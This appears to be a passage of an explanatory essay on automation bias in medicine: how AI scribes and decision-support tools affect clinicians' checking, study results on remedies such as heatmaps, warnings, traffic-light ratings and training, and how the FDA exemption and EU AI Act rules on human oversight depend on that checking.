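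An AI scribe can also give the clinician more to read. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) reports a study that found both effects. Clinicians who spend less time on longer notes have less time for each sentence, although they no longer have to type most of the text.

Review can remove many errors. *For the record* cites evidence that review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But this software mostly converts speech into text, and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. An AI scribe also interprets the conversation, so its errors are more likely to read smoothly, as the wrongly expanded abbreviations probably did.

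A thorough review is slow. *For the record* also cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each drafted note. The emergency department study estimated that reading all 248 of its drafts would take 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds each, not counting the time needed to compare them with the evidence. The notes in the two settings differed, but a clinician who allows only enough time to read a draft leaves little time to check it.

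### More checking or more patients?

A clinician who saves time on writing could spend it checking drafts, seeing more patients, doing other work or going home earlier. Some of it seems to go to patients. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a multisite study, possibly the one by Rotenstein and colleagues, in which scribes brought modest time savings and a modest rise in weekly visits. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, clinicians were more likely after 30 days with a scribe to agree that they could fit in extra patients if urgently needed, which shows willingness but doesn't establish that they saw more patients.

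Clinicians in the same study also spent less time on notes after hours, and the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. The study had no comparison group, so the scribes may not account for all of the improvement. Rest might help clinicians check drafts more carefully, but the study did not test this.

AI scribes may not shorten visits much. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation in primary care, documentation fell from 36% of the visit to 11% with a scribe, but the visits were not significantly shorter. The clinicians may have used some of the time to talk to the patient, which could help them remember the visit better when they check the draft.

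Rotenstein and colleagues found that adopters cut their documentation time by 16.0 minutes but their total time in the record by only 13.4. The remaining 2.6 minutes may have gone to other tasks in the record, such as looking up evidence to check a draft, answering messages or ordering tests, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

None of these studies appears to have measured how much of the saved time clinicians spent comparing drafts with independent evidence, or whether they caught fewer errors when their schedules were fuller. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* lists the safety effects of scribes' omissions and false statements among the topics that still need research. Researchers cannot answer these questions from the time a clinician spends in a note, because it combines checking with rewriting and leaves out any checking she does from memory.

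Time saved is also a misleading measure of success, because skipping the review increases it. Suppose a note takes six minutes to write without AI. A doctor who spends 4.5 minutes reviewing a draft saves 1.5 minutes, while one who skims it for a minute saves five. Over 20 notes, the first doctor saves 30 minutes and the second saves 100.

Rotenstein and colleagues found much smaller savings than that, so most adopters probably were not signing every note unread, though the savings may also be smaller because they did not use the scribe at every visit. Saving 16 minutes over 20 patients leaves 48 seconds for each, roughly enough to read a short draft once more. One extra 15-minute appointment would take almost all of the saved time and add another note to check.

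## Ways to keep clinicians checking

A hospital can try to keep clinicians checking by making each check quicker or harder to skip, by teaching them where the software goes wrong, or by giving them more time. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an evaluation that suggests such measures are needed. In 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, reviewers found that a language model had given actively harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final record. Some of the clinicians may have planned the same treatment anyway. The advice also fully removed an existing risk in 118 encounters, and a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure.

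Most remedies add a step, which takes time and attention that a busy clinician is already short of. Suppose a doctor receives 30 recommendations a day, 2% of them wrong, and catches 40% of the mistakes. A new step takes one minute per recommendation and raises her catch rate to 70%. She spends 30 minutes a day on it and catches one more mistake every five or six days, so each extra catch takes about 167 minutes. If a mistake does 600 minutes' worth of harm, as in the earlier examples, the step is well worth adding.

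When a queue makes each minute three times as valuable, each extra catch takes the equivalent of 500 minutes, so the step is still barely worthwhile. But a doctor with a queue may also hurry through the step. If the hurried step raises her catch rate only to 50%, each extra catch takes the equivalent of 1,500 minutes, and she would do better to skip it.

### Explanations and heatmaps

An explanation makes checking quicker if it shows the clinician evidence she can judge for herself. For the woman with Lyme disease, the software could show "five months pregnant" beside the recommended doxycycline, which the doctor could read in a second. Most AI explanations instead describe what influenced the software. A *heatmap*, for example, colours the parts of an image that most affected the AI's answer. A clinician who understands heatmaps and knows what is relevant in the image can infer that the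 answer is unreliable if the colour falls on something irrelevant.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested heatmaps with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). The participants judged whether patients with sudden breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the advice came from deliberately biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the participants, chosen at random, saw heatmaps with the advice. Without AI, participants were right 73% of the time.

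| Source of the advice | Change in accuracy without heatmaps, in points | Change in accuracy with heatmaps, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients, but this did little to make clinicians more wary. The difference of about 2 points could have been due to chance. The interval runs from 3 points worse with heatmaps to 7 points better, so heatmaps might have prevented some of the harm, but not all of it.

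A 2026 study in Milan, led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane, got a much better result by adding heatmaps to an AI's ratings. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first alone, then with the AI's ratings, and finally with ratings and heatmaps. The researchers had shifted 30% of the ratings by one category. When the AI's rating appeared first, the radiologists followed the altered ratings 36.1% of the time without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. Among the least experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0%.

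Only two of the radiologists were in this less experienced group, so their improvement was a drop from 25 errors in 60 readings to 12. The heatmaps also always came last, after the radiologists had read every mammogram twice and had a whole round to become suspicious of the AI.

Where the mistakes came from may matter even more. The Milan researchers altered the ratings themselves, so the heatmaps presumably still reflected the model's original reading. An alarming rating beside an unremarkable heatmap would have been a good clue that something was wrong. In Michigan, the biased models produced both the wrong answers and the heatmaps. In real software, mistakes also come from the model, so the Michigan trial is probably the better guide, although breast radiologists may be better than general hospital staff at judging what a heatmap shows.

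Heatmaps may also add little when the AI is not deliberately biased. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

Explanations that list the facts behind a score have had mixed effects. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* tested such a list with 23 professionals who were deciding whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The list did not significantly change their trust in the tool or their understanding of it. The study reports less automation bias with explanations, but some participants needed more effort to use the tool and became more inclined to accept what confirmed their own view.

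### Written reasoning and links to sources

A language model can explain its reasoning in words, which the clinician can compare with the case. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The table shows how often they gave the model's diagnosis, or the first one on its list, when the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong and when both were right.

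| What the model provided | Average length, in words | Agreed when both were wrong | Agreed when both were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 63 | 30.6% | 90.1% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 209 | 80.0% | 87.7% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 189 | 30.4% | 90.8% |

The radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses just as often when they saw step-by-step reasoning as when they saw a short answer a third as long. At 240 words a minute, the reasoning would take about half a minute longer to read per case.

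Radiologists shown the model's step-by-step reasoning were nevertheless 7 points more accurate overall than those shown the short answer. This may be partly because the model was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it did not. Radiologists shown the reasoning still did better in an analysis that adjusted for the model's mistakes, but they had no significant advantage in one limited to cases in which all three outputs were equally right or wrong.

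Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop looking for a sixth diagnosis because a list of five seems complete. However, the three kinds of output were wrong on different cases, and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes alone, so the list may not have caused all of the difference.

Links to sources seem more promising because they point clinicians to evidence outside the model. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, passages that seemed to support a wrong answer often led physicians to give up a right one. But the passages were informative overall, since the model was right on 93% of the questions for which most raters thought a passage supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. Clinicians therefore have reason to check an answer more closely when no passage appears to support it.

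Chanda and colleagues propose that software should show whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same disease. This could reduce the harm from misleading passages, but physicians would still have to read the sources. The researchers expected participants to need 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions with up to five passages each. At that pace, a doctor who received 30 recommendations a day would spend about 40 minutes to an hour on them.

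### Deciding before seeing the advice

A clinician who commits to an answer before seeing the software's can search the evidence without the software directing her attention. Checks are then most useful in the cases where the two answers differ. In the earlier invented example, the doctor and the software disagreed in 34 of 100 cases, which included 7 of the software's 10 mistakes. Checking only those 34 cases would cover most of the mistakes with about a third of the checks, but she would first have to answer all 100 cases herself. That may be reasonable if she can read an image in ten seconds, but it defeats the purpose of a tool that saves her twenty minutes of reading.

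Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice has had mixed results so far. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, online participants working against a timer followed poor advice less often if they answered first. In the Milan study, the order seemed to matter much less, with error rates of 36.1% when the AI's rating came first and 33.9% when it came second.

Those two rates from Milan aren't quite comparable, because the rate when the AI came first also includes errors that the radiologists would have made alone, while the rate when it came second includes only correct ratings that they gave up. If their first ratings were correct 86% of the time, as their unaided ratings were on the unaltered cases, they gave up about 39% of their correct ratings when the AI came second. The altered ratings were only one category away, so accepting them may have seemed like a small concession.

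Having clinicians answer before they see advice can also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when given before the doctors formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. In the study by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists who had answered first adopted correct advice in only 10% of the cases they had got wrong. Physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues also answered first, but adopted correct advice in 64% of such cases.

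A hospital could require other pauses, such as a delay before the doctor can accept a recommendation or a box in which she must state her reasons. These steps make her spend time on the decision but don't ensure that she pays attention. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians had to rate every passage and still gave up right answers. Forced steps can also delay care, as they did for the four patients in the warfarin trial.

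### Warnings

A warning that the software makes mistakes takes a few seconds to read and should persuade clinicians that a check is more likely to be worthwhile. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments with 616 students and online participants, who were not recruited as clinicians. The participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in a picture of tissue. A supposed AI gave advice on 60 pictures, ten of which were of a type it always got wrong.

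| Experiment | Errors when the AI was wrong, with a warning | Errors when the AI was wrong, without a warning | Errors on the same pictures, with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 29% | n/a |
| 2: General warning about AI mistakes | 17% | 30% | n/a |
| 3: The same general warning | 32% | 35% | 4% |

In the first experiment, one group learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and another learned that 80% were right, which is equivalent. The group given the 80% figure made errors on 20% of the pictures where the AI was wrong. Vicente and Matute recommend that developers state the error rate instead of the accuracy, but the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance.

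The general warning seemed to help in the second experiment but hardly at all in the third. Across both experiments, people made errors on average about 24% of the time with the warning and 32% without it. Even with the warning, participants in the third experiment did far worse than people who had no AI.

Participants then judged more pictures with the AI switched off. In the third experiment, people who had seen the warning still made the AI's mistake on 15% of the relevant pictures, compared with 24% for those who had used the AI without the warning and 6% for those who had never had AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped people avoid learning the AI's mistake. The difference between 15% and 24% was not significant, but the difference was larger in the second experiment (14% with the warning and 28% without).

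In medicine, people also seem to make many errors despite being warned. Goddard told her general practitioners that some of the advice might be wrong, and Lyell and colleagues told their medical students the same about the alerts, but both groups still made many errors after wrong advice. Neither experiment had a group without a warning, so errors might have been more common without it. Repeating the warning beside every recommendation could help clinicians remember it for longer, but they might soon close it unread, as they do with other alerts.

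### A traffic light for each recommendation

A busy doctor can't tell from a general warning which of 30 recommendations to check. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a more specific signal. (A *nudge* changes how a choice appears but leaves people free to choose.) They gave 72 physicians with training in AI six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted serious mistakes into three of the recommendations.

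Half the physicians, chosen at random, saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a standard test. For each recommendation, they also saw a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light that showed the average rating from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

A coloured light takes almost no time to read, so this remedy may suit a busy clinic better than most. It could also save time if it helped doctors focus their checks on doubtful cases. But the light is itself automated advice, and a doctor who rejects a recommendation because the light is red may have deferred to three models instead of checking the recommendation.

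Any harm from that depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If they also missed the pregnancy, the doctor would see a green light beside the doxycycline and have even less reason to read the record. Other models may detect mistakes that researchers insert into one model's answer more easily than mistakes that all of them would make. Repeating the trial with ChatGPT's own errors would therefore be more informative.

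### Withheld advice and planted mistakes

Software could also withhold advice when its confidence is low, leaving the clinician to work out those cases alone. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a strategy of this kind that reduced automation bias. Its benefit depends on how good the clinician is at these cases.

Suppose the software gives high-confidence advice in 80 of 100 cases and is right in 76 of them, and gives low-confidence advice in the other 20 and is right in 14. Withholding the low-confidence advice removes 6 of the software's 10 mistakes, but also 14 right answers. If a doctor would otherwise have followed all the advice, withholding it improves her accuracy only if she gets more than 14 of those 20 cases right on her own. These are likely to be hard cases, so they will take her longer than most.

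Software that answers only when it finds enough evidence might give no advice most of the time. The system that Chanda and colleagues built rated its evidence as sufficient for only 2,207 of 4,855 questions, and their experiment used questions from this group. If the system had declined to answer the others, doctors would have had no help from it with more than half of the questions.

The screen should also say clearly when the software has no recommendation. Otherwise, a doctor may take the silence to mean that nothing is wrong, which is how omission errors arise.

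A hospital could instead add deliberate mistakes to the advice, so that clinicians find mistakes often enough to stay alert. Airports do this with baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The hospital would have to reveal each planted mistake before it could affect a patient. It should also tell clinicians which ones they missed, since a mistake they never learn about gives them no reason to be more careful.

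Planting mistakes would also let a hospital measure how well clinicians check. If it planted one a week for each doctor, then over a working year of about 45 weeks it could estimate each doctor's catch rate to within about 13 percentage points. Real mistakes are often too rare to give such an estimate, and the ones a doctor misses may go unnoticed.

But planted mistakes can encourage too much checking. If software is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and a three-minute check catches 70% of mistakes, the check prevents less than half a minute's worth of harm on average. A doctor who received 30 recommendations a day and checked them all for planted mistakes would spend 90 minutes a day checking. Planted mistakes make more sense when the software is less reliable, or when a missed mistake could be fatal.

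### Training

A clinician who knows how a tool fails can recognise the cases that need a check. Training also happens outside the clinic, so it takes no time from consultations. A 20-hour course averages about five and a half minutes a day over a working year of 220 days.

An earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

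| Measure | Recommendations without inserted errors | Recommendations with errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 (8.3–19.7) |
| Right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 (10.0–26.6) |

These figures are averages across all six cases. If the errors lowered reasoning scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who saw the errors was probably larger.

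The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable, but it had no untrained group, so it doesn't measure the effect of the training. Untrained physicians might have lost 40 points instead of 28, or no more than the trained ones. The loss is larger than the 7.6 points that physicians gained from the traffic lights in the later trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

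Practice with the mistakes of a particular tool may be more useful than general lessons about AI. Pesapane and colleagues recommend teaching radiologists about common AI failures and reviewing cases in which the radiologist and the AI disagreed. Some medical schools are starting AI training earlier. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's limits with an exercise using a chatbot.

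Medical training may matter as much as training about language models. A doctor who understands language models well but doesn't know that doxycycline is unsuitable in pregnancy can read a pregnant patient's whole record and still not notice that a model was wrong to recommend the drug.

### More time to check

The remedies so far all try to improve checking without changing clinicians' workload. According to work on human oversight cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, a clinician needs the mental space to think and the authority to overrule the software, in addition to being present. They suggest that hospitals monitor how often clinicians agree with wrong advice and how long verification takes. If the burden becomes too great, a hospital could redesign the work or restrict the software until it has tested the changes.

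Giving clinicians enough time to check recommendations would leave less time for appointments. Checking 30 recommendations a day for three minutes each would take a doctor 90 minutes, or six 15-minute appointments. If she checked only the 10 that differed from her own first opinion, she would need 30 minutes, or two appointments. A hospital can recover some of that time by removing useless alerts and putting the evidence on the same screen as the advice.

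More time helps only if clinicians use it to check. The medical students in the prescribing experiment had no time limit and still skipped many checks. In the alien experiment, people followed poor advice less often without a timer, but the pathologists made just as many negative consultations without one. Clinicians may therefore need both extra time and something that shows them where to look, such as a conflicting first opinion or a well-tested warning light.

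Shorter shifts may prevent many errors unrelated to software, but would less clearly reduce deference to automated advice. Students who had missed a night's sleep checked more thoroughly than rested ones, and the Swedish telephone nurses changed little between the start and end of a shift. Shorter shifts also mean more handovers, in which staff can lose information they need for a check.

Of these remedies, answering before seeing the advice has been tested most directly under load. Swaroop and colleagues varied both the order of the advice and the time limit, and found that answering first helped more with a timer than without one, but their participants were not clinicians. The trials of heatmaps, written reasoning, source links, warnings, traffic lights and training described here did not compare busy participants with unhurried ones. In the 2025 training trial, for instance, the physicians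 had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and no patients waiting.

A trial could fill this gap by randomly assigning clinicians to a remedy or no remedy, and to a short or long list of cases to complete in the same amount of time. A remedy that worked only with the short list would be of little use on a crowded ward. The researchers would also need to count unfinished cases, since a remedy could improve decisions about some patients by leaving others unseen.

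### Two rules that depend on a clinician's check

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. The Food and Drug Administration explains how it applies the exemption in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't qualify either, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review.

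The exemption allows for the time a check takes, but whether software qualifies depends on the urgency of the decision, not on how busy the clinician is. Choosing an antibiotic for Lyme disease is not an emergency, so prescribing software could qualify even if the doctor has two minutes per patient. Malcom and Smith note that the FDA has called for AI models to have logic that clinicians can review. In the Michigan trial, however, clinicians could see what had influenced the biased models and still followed them. The exemption requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation, but it does not require evidence that they do so at the pace of an ordinary clinic.

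Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. Vicente and Matute explain that developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

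A warning roughly amounts to making people aware of automation bias, and in Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who received one still made errors on 32% of the pictures where the AI was wrong. Vicente and Matute point out that current laws do not define adequate supervision. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require developers to test oversight at a realistic workload. Other parts of the Act require developers to consider the setting in which people will use the system, and require organisations that use it to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support. None of them specifies how much time a clinician should have for a check.
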